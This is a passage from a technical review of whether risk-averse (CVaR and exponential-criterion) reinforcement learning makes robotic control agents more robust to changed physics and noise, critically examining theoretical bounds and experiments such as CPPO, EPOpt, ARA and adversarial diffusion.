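change in average return ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × D × value function range,

where D is the largest distance between the old and new next-state distributions for any state and action.

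In one step, moving a share D of the probability from the best state to the worst lowers the average value by D times the range. The factor γ/(1 − γ) adds up this effect over all later steps. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) proves that a penalty proportional to the range gives the exact worst case for one class of bounded changes. Ying and colleagues' own proof gives a bound half as large, because the factor of 2 isn't needed, but this makes little difference to what follows.

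At γ = 0.99, the multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198. If D is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1.98 times the range (the difference between the best and worst states). In a deterministic simulator, any change of mass that alters the next state makes D equal to 1, so the bound is 198 times the range whether the added mass is a gram or a kilogram.

Ying and colleagues found that larger changes in mass reduced performance more and described this as consistent with their bound, but the bound can't distinguish large from small changes of mass in MuJoCo. A measure based on how far apart the resulting states are would be more informative. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) takes this approach, training the agent against the worst value among states close to the one it would normally reach next.

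A better proof wouldn't solve the problem either. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the tightest possible bound that depends only on the size of the change, for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, this bound still allows a loss of 49.7 out of a maximum return of 100.

Their proof includes an environment where the loss is this large. It has a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a bad state that gives none, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. After the change, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of moving from the good state to the bad one, where it stays. Its average return from the good state falls from 100 to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result to argue that improvements must come from the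 training objective rather than from tighter analysis.

Ying and colleagues prove a similar bound for observation shifts:

change in average return ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × D′ × value function range + 2/(1 − γ) × D′ × R,

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. D′ is the largest distance between the action probabilities the policy would choose in the true state and those it chooses from the faulty observation. At γ = 0.99 and D′ = 0.01, this allows a loss of 0.99 times the range plus 2R.

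Unlike D, D′ depends partly on the agent. If the agent's actions follow a normal distribution and the noise moves the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, D′ is about 0.04. If the policy is deterministic, any change in its action makes D′ equal to 1. An agent that reacts less sharply to small changes in its input therefore has a better bound. A CVaR objective doesn't directly encourage this.

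### Does a CVaR constraint reduce the gap?

Ying and colleagues use their bounds to justify CPPO, a risk-averse version of PPO that maximises average return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a threshold. They want to reduce the range of the value function by raising the value of the worst state, but focusing only on that state could make the agent too pessimistic, so they use the CVaR of the starting states' values instead. Because these values are difficult to estimate, they substitute the CVaR of the returns, which they can calculate from complete episodes. They prove that the CVaR of the returns is never higher than the CVaR of the starting states' values, so keeping the returns' CVaR above a threshold keeps the starting states' CVaR above it too.

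But the value function range depends on the worst state anywhere, which usually isn't a starting state. By default, Gymnasium's Hopper starts almost perfectly upright at a height of 1.25, and the episode ends if its height drops below 0.7 or it tilts more than 0.2 radians. A Hopper that is about to fall has little return left to earn, and a constraint on the returns of episodes that start upright doesn't directly change that. If every episode began in the same state, Ying and colleagues' theorem would only mean that the worst episodes have a lower average return than all episodes together.

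Lobel and Parr's example shows how large the gap can be. If the agent always starts in the good state, every training episode has a return of 100, so its CVaR is 100 at every risk level. The agent therefore meets any CVaR constraint that can be met. But the bad state has a value of 0, so the value function range is also 100, the largest possible, and the agent loses half its return after the change.

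The constraint also doesn't limit the value of the best state. As an agent improves, its good states become more valuable, while a state in which the robot is about to fall still has a value near zero. A better agent can therefore have a wider range of state values, which weakens the guarantee.

Similarly, an agent that earns very little has a small range. Ying and colleagues noted that two weak algorithms stayed robust when the robots' mass was changed, and attributed this to the algorithms' low range. One of these was PG-CMDP, an earlier CVaR-based method. Its average return on the four-legged Ant was 7.4 before any change, compared with 3,514.7 for CPPO, so its return could fall very little.

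CPPO did better than the other agents in several of the tests with changed mass or noisy observations. This could mean that CVaR training helps, but it isn't evidence that the value function range is the reason. Ying and colleagues report returns but don't measure the value function ranges, and CPPO's high returns suggest that its range may well have been larger than the weaker agents'.

### What the theory still predicts

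The dual form supports the prediction that risk-averse training should help most when the test makes accidents more common and the agent saw enough of those accidents in training to learn from them. For example, a risk-averse agent trained on a floor with occasional slippery patches should have an advantage when there are more of them. There is less reason to expect an advantage if the training floor was never slippery.

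Caution can also help with changes that the theorem doesn't cover, if the same behaviour protects against both the old danger and the new one. In Chow and colleagues' own experiment, for example, two agents planned routes across a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. The penalty was 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, and each move had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring square. The agents were planners that knew the map, not deep reinforcement-learning agents. One was risk-neutral and the other used CVaR at α = 0.11.

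Chow and colleagues had a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse agent plan on the original map, then tested them on 20 altered maps, where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved to a neighbouring square. Over 400 runs each, 20 per map, the risk-neutral agent failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse agent failed 5 times. The risk-averse agent's successful routes had an average cost of 18.9, only about 4% higher than the risk-neutral agent's 18.1.

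The theorem can't fully explain this result, because crashing in a square that was empty on the original map had a probability of zero during planning. The likely explanation is that the risk-averse agent stayed further from obstacles in case a random move pushed it into one, and the extra space also helped when an obstacle moved by one square. The extra space wouldn't protect it from an obstacle that appeared in the middle of its route. The experiment used only one original map, so it is weak evidence about other layouts.

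A deep agent might also avoid a new hazard because its network responds to the hazard as it would to a familiar one. A risk-neutral agent's network can generalise in this way too, so risk-averse training would have an advantage here only if learning from the worst episodes made the network better at recognising danger in general. Neither CVaR's dual form nor the value function range gives a reason to expect that.

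## Do risk-averse agents cope better with changed physics?

Risk-averse agents often get higher returns than risk-neutral agents after the physics change, but many of them already did so before the change, so their higher returns afterwards don't show that the change hurt them less. The evidence that risk aversion helps is strongest for agents trained in many versions of a simulator, although much of their success comes from the variety itself. Almost all of these experiments measured return or task success, such as whether a robot kept walking, rather than whether the agent stayed within a cost limit.

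### Noisy motors

*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) compares a risk-averse distributional agent, trained at several values of α, with a risk-neutral version of the same algorithm. For each state and action, the critic produces 51 samples of the return. The risk-neutral actor learns to raise the average of all 51, while the risk-averse actor at α = 0.5 learns to raise the average of the lowest 25.

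The agents learned to walk or run in three tasks: BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, and MuJoCo's HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Singh and colleagues tested them by adding random noise to the forces at the robot's joints, as an imperfect motor might. They used four noise levels, including zero, and trained each agent five times.

The best α differed between environments. In BipedalWalker, every risk-averse agent beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. In HalfCheetah, the best agent had α = 0.9, which is barely risk-averse because it leaves out only the best tenth of the samples. In Walker2d, the best agent had α = 0.5. Picking the best of several α values after the test biases the comparison towards the risk-averse agents.

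In all three tasks, the agents that did best with noise also did best without it, so their advantage under noise could be one they already had. In Walker2d, however, the risk-neutral agent was also the most sensitive to noise, so its performance seems to have dropped more than that of the other agents.

It isn't clear that these agents learned to avoid accidents by optimizing CVaR. MuJoCo's physics are deterministic, and so is the policy whose returns the critic estimates. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a given state and action should therefore lead to only one return, so all 51 samples should be the same. Any spread between them probably comes from the critic's errors and from changes in the policy during training. An actor that relies on the lowest samples is less likely to favor actions whose values the critic has overestimated, which can help in ordinary training too. This would explain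 why the advantage appeared even without noise.

The noise was also partly familiar to the agents. During training, they explored by adding random noise to their actions, so they had already been in many of the states that slightly wrong joint forces lead to.

### Changes in body mass

CPPO, developed by Ying and colleagues, is PPO with a constraint on the CVaR of the return. In each round, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm adjusts its estimate of the α-quantile of their returns. It then makes a PPO update with an added penalty. If an episode's return is d below the quantile, the penalty makes that episode's actions less probable in proportion to λd/α. As in average-cost agents, the multiplier λ rises while the agent breaks the constraint, that is, while the CVaR is below its threshold.

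Ying and colleagues set the threshold to the average return of the worst episodes in the previous batch, so it changes as the agent improves. They count a larger share of episodes as "worst" when setting the threshold than when applying the constraint. For example, the worst 10% of episodes might have to do as well on average as the worst 20% did in the previous batch. An agent that has stopped improving can't do that unless its worst returns are all equal, so λ keeps rising, and in practice the constraint acts as a growing penalty on bad episodes rather than a fixed limit.

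Ying and colleagues compared CPPO with four other algorithms and trained ten policies with each. Three of the others are risk-neutral: PPO, an older policy-gradient method (VPG), and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. The fourth is PG-CMDP, the earlier CVaR method. These are some of the average returns with the standard physics:

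| Task | PPO | CPPO | CPPO's lead over PPO | PG-CMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 | 3,515 | 4% | 7 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 | 3,194 | 8% | 597 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 | 3,681 | 13% | 929 |
| Hopper | 2,726 | 3,145 | 15% | 1,039 |
| Swimmer | 122 | 183 | 50% | 55 |

Ying and colleagues then changed the robot's mass in every task except Ant, without further training. Returns fell as the mass moved further above or below its standard value. CPPO did better than the other algorithms, most clearly in Swimmer and Hopper, but those were the tasks where it already had its largest leads. If a change of mass lowered both CPPO's and PPO's returns by 1,000 points in Hopper, CPPO would still finish 419 points ahead. The paper plots the returns at each mass but gives no figures for the size of the drop, and the pattern it describes would be expected if the two agents had lost similar amounts.

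PG-CMDP's returns changed little with mass, but they were low to begin with. In Hopper, it averaged 1,039 with a standard deviation of 21 across the ten policies. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, up to 1,000 steps, so this agent may have learned little more than how to stand, which it could also do with a heavier torso.

CPPO's original lead may not be reliable either. When Foffano and colleagues trained CPPO and PPO again in 2025, CPPO averaged 2,596 in Hopper with standard physics, compared with 2,999 for PPO. The standard errors were about 300 and 430, so neither was clearly better. CPPO also scored lower in HalfCheetah but higher in Walker2d, again with overlapping errors.

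TRPO, a risk-neutral algorithm, averaged 2,391 in Hopper in Ying and colleagues' experiments and 3,270 in Foffano and colleagues', which shows how much the training set-up can matter. The difference is more than twice CPPO's original lead over PPO, so the 2022 scores shouldn't be read as a current ranking.

### Changes in pole length

The CPPO experiments would be easier to interpret if the agents had performed equally well before the change. This was roughly the case in Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*. Their agents don't use CVaR. Instead, they maximise

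(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return. For small β, this is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times its variance. An agent with a negative β is therefore risk-averse and one with a positive β is risk-seeking.

Noorani and colleagues used two simple tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up. The pole's length was 0.5 in training and ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 in testing. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. The length of the first link was 1.0 in training and ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 in testing. Each result comes from ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

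They applied the exponential criterion to REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, and to an actor-critic algorithm. At the original pole length, the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions that learned the tasks had similar average scores. In Cart-Pole, the risk-neutral REINFORCE agent did very well near that length, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes soon fell as the length changed. The risk-averse agent remained stable over a wider range of lengths. Since the agents had similar average scores before the change, this is better evidence than the CPPO experiments that risk aversion can reduce the drop in performance.

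However, the risk-seeking agents also did better than the risk-neutral ones. With REINFORCE, they stayed stable over a wider range of pole lengths, and with the actor-critic algorithm in Cart-Pole, they were slightly more robust. The risk-averse agents did best in both cases, but caution can't explain the risk-seeking agents' advantage over the risk-neutral ones.

A likely explanation is that the exponential criterion changes how the agents learn as well as what they prefer. The REINFORCE version weights each action by (1/β)exp(βR), where R is the discounted reward that followed it. At β = −0.1, the weight is −3.7 when R = 10 and −0.003 when R = 80, so the agent learns almost entirely from failures. At β = 0.1, the weights for the same rewards are 27 and about 29,800, so it learns almost entirely from successes.

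Noorani and colleagues argue that the exponential also works as a built-in baseline, a quantity that policy-gradient methods subtract from returns to make learning less noisy. Without a baseline, risk-neutral REINFORCE couldn't learn Acrobot at all. In Cart-Pole, the risk-neutral actor-critic agent needed 5,000 episodes to match what the other versions learned in 2,000. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from better training rather than caution.

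In Cart-Pole, the amount of risk aversion didn't have to be chosen carefully. With the actor-critic algorithm, small negative values of β generally gave stable results at pole lengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In Acrobot, the risk-averse actor-critic agent was more robust only when the change in length was small.

Noorani and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the risk-averse policy reaches a given return in a changed environment. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of episodes have changed and is infinite if a previously impossible episode becomes possible. In these deterministic tasks, a new pole length makes such episodes possible, so the bound doesn't cover it, just as CVaR's dual form doesn't cover a change of mass in MuJoCo.

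### Training on many robots

One way around this problem is to vary the physics during training. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, did this with an algorithm that optimises CVaR across many simulated robots. In their Hopper experiments, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 240 robots with random values for torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
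2. The agent plays one episode with each robot, without being told which values the robot has.
3. As in the CVaR policy gradient, the algorithm updates the policy on only the worst fraction α of episodes, here using TRPO.

At α = 0.1, this leaves 24 episodes per round. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training on so few from the start was unstable, because the agent didn't explore enough to find good behaviour. So they trained on all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

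In one test, ordinary TRPO agents trained on a Hopper with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 often fell over when the mass was even slightly different. An EPOpt agent with α = 0.1, trained on masses that varied around 6, did well on almost all the masses tested. But unlike the TRPO agents, this agent was both risk-averse and trained on many masses.

Rajeswaran and colleagues separated the two effects by running EPOpt at α = 1, which uses every episode and is risk-neutral. They tested the following agents on a grid of Hoppers with different physical parameters:

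| Training | Average return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, risk-neutral | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many robots, α = 1 (risk-neutral) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Many robots, α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Many robots, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many robots, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on many robots nearly doubled the average return, even without risk aversion. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th-percentile return. This is the clearest evidence so far that caution helps, because the two agents trained on the same distribution of robots and differed only in α.

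The risk-averse agent did better mostly because it failed less often. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that a return of about 2,500 means the Hopper kept moving forward for the whole episode without falling. The risk-neutral agent fell short of this in more than a quarter of tests, compared with between 5% and 10% for the risk-averse agent at α = 0.1. The risk-averse agent could still fail badly, and its 5th-percentile return was 1,618. Reducing α further to 0.05 hardly improved the 5th percentile and lowered the average return by another 174 points.

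These tests mostly show how well an agent handles the kinds of robot it trained on. In a harder test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training, varied only friction, damping and inertia, and then tested the agent with other masses. The EPOpt agent at α = 0.1 still coped with a wide range of masses, though not as wide as when the mass had varied in training. Training with one kind of physical change therefore seems to help with another. However, the comparison agent was trained on a single robot, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from risk aversion and how much from the variety in training.

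### A wider test of EPOpt

EPOpt did much less well in an independent comparison. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested versions of EPOpt built on two risk-neutral algorithms, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C updates the policy after every few steps using a critic's estimates. The researchers also tested PPO and A2C on their own, and a method that tries to adapt to each new environment. That method did poorly overall.

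There were six tasks, each with three versions:

- In the standard version, all physical parameters stay at their usual values.
- In the random version, they vary from episode to episode within a moderate range. The density of Hopper's torso, for example, varies between 750 and 1,250.
- In the extreme version, they fall outside that range, so the density is either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500.

Packer and colleagues trained the agents for 15,000 episodes, then measured their success rate over 1,000 test episodes. Each task had its own goal, such as walking 20 metres for Hopper. They repeated the full search for good training settings five times. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates from three tests. In two of these, agents trained on the standard version were tested on the random and extreme versions. In the third, agents trained on the random version were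 tested on the extreme one.

Averaged over the six tasks, the results with ordinary feed-forward networks were:

| Agent | Success on the standard version | Success within the random range | Extrapolation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (risk-neutral) | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO (risk-neutral) | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO, α = 0.1 | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| EPOpt with A2C, α = 0.1 | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

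Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalise better overall than methods designed to generalise, and that training in varied environments may be more effective. EPOpt improved PPO, but the combination still didn't extrapolate as well as A2C alone, and adding EPOpt to A2C made A2C much worse. With recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier steps, EPOpt did badly with both algorithms.

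EPOpt may have failed with A2C because it updated the policy too rarely. A2C is designed for frequent small updates, normally one every 5 to 15 steps, whereas EPOpt waits for 100 complete episodes, which allows only 150 rounds of training in total. Too much caution probably wasn't the cause, because α started at 1, as in the original experiments, and dropped to 0.1 only after 10,000 of the 15,000 episodes. The agent did badly even on the standard version of most tasks.

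EPOpt's gain with PPO also looks different when the tasks are separated. These are the extrapolation scores:

| Task | Actions | PPO | EPOpt with PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Discrete | 86.2% | 73.6% | 93.6% |
| MountainCar | Discrete | 90.2% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Acrobot | Discrete | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.6% |
| Pendulum | Continuous | 0% | 54.7% | 90.3% |
| HalfCheetah | Continuous | 38.5% | 53.4% | 40.5% |
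| Hopper | Continuous | 10.4% | 21.4% | 1.6% |

Pendulum accounts for 9.1 of the 10.9 points that EPOpt added to PPO's average. After training on the standard version of this task, PPO never succeeded, even when the physics stayed the same. This failure was enough to make PPO's extrapolation score 0%, because the score is a geometric mean, which is zero if any component is zero. EPOpt's gain in Pendulum therefore comes from learning the task rather than from coping with new physics. Without Pendulum, the averages are 58.0% for PPO, 60.2% for EPOpt with PPO and 58.4% for A2C. EPOpt's advantage over PPO shrinks to 2.2 points, and A2C no longer leads EPOpt.

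HalfCheetah and Hopper are more encouraging because EPOpt with PPO had the best extrapolation score in both, but the scores varied widely over the five repetitions. In Hopper, EPOpt averaged 11 points higher than PPO, with standard deviations of 16.6 points for EPOpt and 6.8 for PPO.

The extrapolation score also combines results from agents trained on identical robots with results from agents trained on varied ones. Two of its three components come from agents trained only on the standard version, where every robot is the same. During that training, EPOpt's worst episodes result only from different starting states and the agent's random actions, as they do for CPPO. A separate score for agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one would better measure whether caution learned on many robots extends to unfamiliar ones.

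### Why did only the continuous tasks benefit?

EPOpt noticeably improved PPO in the three tasks with continuous actions and in none of the others. Packer and colleagues took this as a sign that continuous actions are important to EPOpt's success, but they didn't test why. One possible reason is that continuous actions let an agent adjust its caution by small amounts. A Hopper agent can push off a little less hard, whereas a Cart-Pole agent can only push left or right with a fixed force.

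The discrete tasks also left less room for improvement, because PPO already scored at least 65% in all three. Two of them give the agent little to be cautious about. In MountainCar, the agent has to drive up a hill within 110 steps, and the worst outcome is taking too long. Acrobot's goal is also to finish quickly. Only Cart-Pole has an accident to avoid, which is the pole falling, and EPOpt made the extrapolation score worse in that task.

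MountainCar isn't a good test of harder conditions, since PPO did better on the extrapolation tests (90.2%) than within the moderate range (84.1%). Packer and colleagues suspect that many of the extreme settings were easy because they combined a light car with a strong push, and their results for A2C support this.

Some risk-neutral agents also learned to move more carefully. On HalfCheetah, Packer and colleagues noticed that PPO and A2C agents trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. This made them slower but apparently less likely to fall, and they could recover after landing on their faces. If falls are common enough in training, they lower the average return, so a risk-neutral agent also has a reason to avoid them.

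### Opponents and generated episodes

Later methods try to create difficult conditions without a hand-picked range of robots, for example by training an opponent. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), a driving agent and an opponent take turns controlling a simulated car. The driver prefers actions for which several value networks give similar estimates, while the opponent looks for actions for which the estimates differ and tries to make the driver fail. Pan and colleagues report substantially fewer crashes than for agents trained without an opponent. That comparison supports training with an opponent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion. The paper's measure of risk is also closer to epistemic uncertainty than to CVaR.

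Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the agent risk-averse about which physics it will face. Their method covers a range of possible transitions around those seen in a single training environment and gives more weight to the unfavourable ones. They report that it improved both performance and safety when the physics changed in control tasks with safety constraints.

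The adversarial diffusion method of Foffano and colleagues also trains in one environment, but it uses a diffusion model to generate episodes with low returns. The model turns random noise into an episode over many small steps. At each step, the algorithm shifts the episode's states in the direction that lowers the predicted return. It limits these shifts so that, in theory, no episode becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the same limit as in CVaR's dual form. If α were 0.1 and this limit were split equally across 100 steps, each step could change an episode's probability by a factor of only about 1.02. The agent trains on the generated episodes and then collects new ones in the real simulator to train the diffusion model.

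This method has a close risk-neutral counterpart in PolyGRAD, the algorithm on which Foffano and colleagues built theirs. PolyGRAD also generates episodes with a diffusion model but doesn't steer them towards low returns. The average returns with standard physics were:

| Agent | Type | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion | Risk-averse | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
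| PolyGRAD | Risk-neutral | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| TRPO | Risk-neutral | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 |
| PPO | Risk-neutral | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| CPPO | Risk-averse | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 |
| M2TD3 | Trained for the worst case | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |

Foffano and colleagues then changed one physical parameter at a time, such as body mass, ground friction or gravity. Adversarial diffusion had the highest return in most of the tests, but in HalfCheetah and Walker2d it had also been ahead before the change. Hopper is more informative because PolyGRAD started slightly ahead of adversarial diffusion, by 67 points, and did worse than it once the physics had changed, so PolyGRAD must have lost more. This suggests that training on bad episodes reduced the drop in return. The two algorithms are so similar that comparing them gives stronger evidence than comparing CPPO and PPO from different implementations.

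The comparison with M2TD3 is less useful. M2TD3 is designed to do well under the worst physics in a given range, but with a return of 362 in Hopper, it had barely learned the task, so beating it after a change of mass proves little about robustness. PPO and TRPO were surprisingly stable, which Foffano and colleagues attribute to well-tuned implementations. CPPO, the other CVaR method in the comparison, had no clear advantage over them even with standard physics, so the way an algorithm finds its bad episodes also seems to matter.

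The results also depend on the task and the size of the change. In Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target, adversarial diffusion matched the other methods or did only slightly better when the arm's motors became stronger or weaker. In some tests on other robots, its return fell considerably under the most extreme changes but remained higher than the other methods' returns. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model generates episodes that are difficult but plausible under the original physics, so it rarely produces the situations that a drastic change would cause.

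## Does the right amount of caution stay the same when conditions change?

Singh and colleagues' agents did best at α = 0.9 in HalfCheetah and α = 0.5 in Walker2d, so the right risk level can differ between robots. If it also differs between conditions, an α that worked well in training may be wrong once the floor is rougher or the load heavier. Tests on a walking robot suggest this happens. Some researchers have therefore built agents that adjust their own caution, but much of these agents' success comes from other parts of their design.

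### Wind and lava

*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) tests fixed risk levels in a small grid world. The agent has to get past lava to reach a goal, and wind sometimes turns the agent in another direction. There is no time limit, so the agent can fail only by falling into the lava.

They calculated the value of each action under a light south wind, which turns the agent 25% of the time, and built a return distribution from the results. The agent then chose its actions by CVaR, with α varied in steps of 0.1. For the test, Schubert and colleagues changed the wind but kept the same return distribution:

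| Wind in the test | Best α | Failure rate at the best α | Average over all α | Failure rate at the worst α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (as in training) | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The paper's table pairs α = 0.1 with the north wind and 0.9 with the east wind, as here, but its text swaps the two values.

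Schubert and colleagues conclude that the best α follows no obvious pattern and choosing it well matters more in riskier conditions, but the differences between the α values are no larger than chance would produce. Each failure rate comes from 100 episodes, so a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If ten values of α were equally good and each faced its own random gusts, the best and worst would differ by about 14 points on average in the north wind and 15 in the east wind. The actual differences were 11 and 15. Chance alone would also widen the gap in riskier conditions, because measured failure rates vary more as the true rate approaches 50%.

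The wind itself had a much clearer effect. The agent failed in only about 5% of episodes when the south wind turned it 90% of the time instead of 25%. With a light wind from a new direction, it failed in 27% or 44% of episodes, and no value of α made it safe. The dual form of CVaR would predict this, because the return distribution described only a south wind.

### A walking robot in eight new conditions

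*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) provides better evidence that the best α changes. Zeng and Dixit trained a simulated four-legged robot with a modified version of CPPO, at five risk levels from 0.05 to 0.75, and compared it with ordinary PPO. The robot learned on flat ground, with some random variation in its joints and noise in its sensors. They trained ten policies at each risk level and ran each one in 1,000 parallel simulations of eight new conditions, without further training.

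Smaller values of α gave higher returns with drifting speed readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. With drifting readings or delayed commands, the policies at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's average return and nearly twice its CVaR. When the friction changed or the robot received out-of-date observations, α = 0.25 was best. PPO was best on a 20-degree slope and when the joints' stiffness varied more widely than in training.

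Zeng and Dixit describe PPO's two best conditions as the closest to training. That would fit the theory, since caution should help least after a small shift. But a 20-degree slope isn't obviously a small change for a robot that learned on flat ground, and it would have been hard to predict that the risk-neutral agent would do better there.

They also tried three of the policies on a real robot, with 15 runs per policy on each surface. All three always succeeded on flat ground, where PPO earned the most reward. The other surfaces were a ramp and a patch of artificial grass with soft cones hidden under it:

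| Policy | Success on ramp | Reward per second on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

With so few runs, a 15-point difference between two policies could easily be chance. However, the robot's failures on the ramp show that too much caution can be a problem. At α = 0.05, it took short steps and couldn't climb the ramp in 30% of attempts. PPO moved faster but was more likely to lose its balance. PPO did best on the simulated slope but worst on the real ramp, so even a simulation of a similar condition may not identify the right risk level.

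### Letting unfamiliarity set the risk level

Schubert and colleagues' solution is Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), which makes an agent more cautious in states that it has rarely visited. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, a technique first used to encourage exploration. This uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for each state the agent visits. The prediction error,

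u = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²,

where f is the fixed network and g the predictor, is usually small for familiar states and larger for unfamiliar ones. ARA divides the error by its running average and sets α = e^(−u). A completely familiar state therefore has an α near 1, a state with average error has an α of about 0.37, and one with three times the average error has an α of about 0.05.

The method assumes that unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. Schubert and colleagues argue this is reasonable because a trained agent avoids failures and so rarely visits nearby states. But if the critic wrongly predicts a narrow range of good returns in an unfamiliar state, lowering α hardly changes the agent's estimate.

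They tested ARA with distributional soft actor-critic on two simulated robots, Ant and Hopper. They compared it with a risk-neutral version and with fixed α values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with five training runs each. In every training episode, the torso's mass and the feet's friction varied randomly by up to 20%. The scores come from evaluations during this training, so this wasn't a zero-shot test.

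On Ant, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's. On Hopper, its final return was about the same as that of the best fixed value, α = 0.75, and only slightly higher than the risk-neutral agent's. But ARA reached that return three times as fast as the risk-neutral agent. The fixed values ranked in opposite orders on the two robots. On Ant, α = 0.25 was the best of them, while α = 0.75 reached only about 60% of ARA's return. But the risk-neutral agent, which was even less cautious, did much better than α = 0.75 on Ant. So the amount of caution alone doesn't explain the ranking, and differences in how well each agent learned probably contributed.

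ARA also had trouble exploring. When Ant's physics didn't vary, some training runs did much worse than others, and the poor ones had lower values of α. These agents seem to have been too cautious to discover how to walk. Someone also still has to choose the formula that determines α from u. Schubert and colleagues also tried α = 1 − u and α = 1 − u², but neither version improved much after the first 200,000 steps on Ant with varying physics.

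In a third task, BipedalWalkerHardcore, a two-legged robot crosses ground with obstacles that change from episode to episode. Schubert and colleagues report that ARA's failure rate was eventually a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of the fixed-α agents'. If both figures are right, the fixed-α agents fell about 1.75 times as often as the risk-neutral one. The agents at α = 0.5 and 0.75 still had higher returns than either ARA or the risk-neutral agent, possibly because the return depends on distance as well as falls, so an agent can improve its worst returns by getting further before it falls. In an easier walking task, Walker2D, both ARA and a fixed α of 0.25 learned to avoid falling sooner than the risk-neutral agent.

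Schubert and colleagues say that ARA affects only the policy network's updates. If so, an unfamiliar state after training would increase u but wouldn't change what the robot does. An agent that recalculates α whenever it chooses an action could respond in a zero-shot test, but these robot experiments don't show how well that would work.

Adapting to unfamiliarity doesn't always reduce accidents either. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) measure unfamiliarity by how much several networks' value estimates disagree. Their agent adjusts its caution about this disagreement as it learns, but is neutral towards ordinary chance. They tested it on a simulated drone, with 500 runs at each of three obstacle densities. At the highest density, the drone reached its target in 64% of runs, compared with 52% for a risk-neutral agent, but it collided in 28%, compared with 25%. It succeeded more often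 because fewer of its runs ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. An agent with a fixed α of 0.5 did worse than the risk-neutral one on both measures, with 48% successes and 32% collisions.

### A risk level for each obstacle

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that adjusts its caution as it moves through a crowd. At each step, a neural network outputs a speed, a turn, a risk level for each of the three nearest obstacles, and an extra safety margin around every obstacle. An optimisation layer then changes the speed and turn as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition.

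This condition uses

h = d² − (r + m)²,

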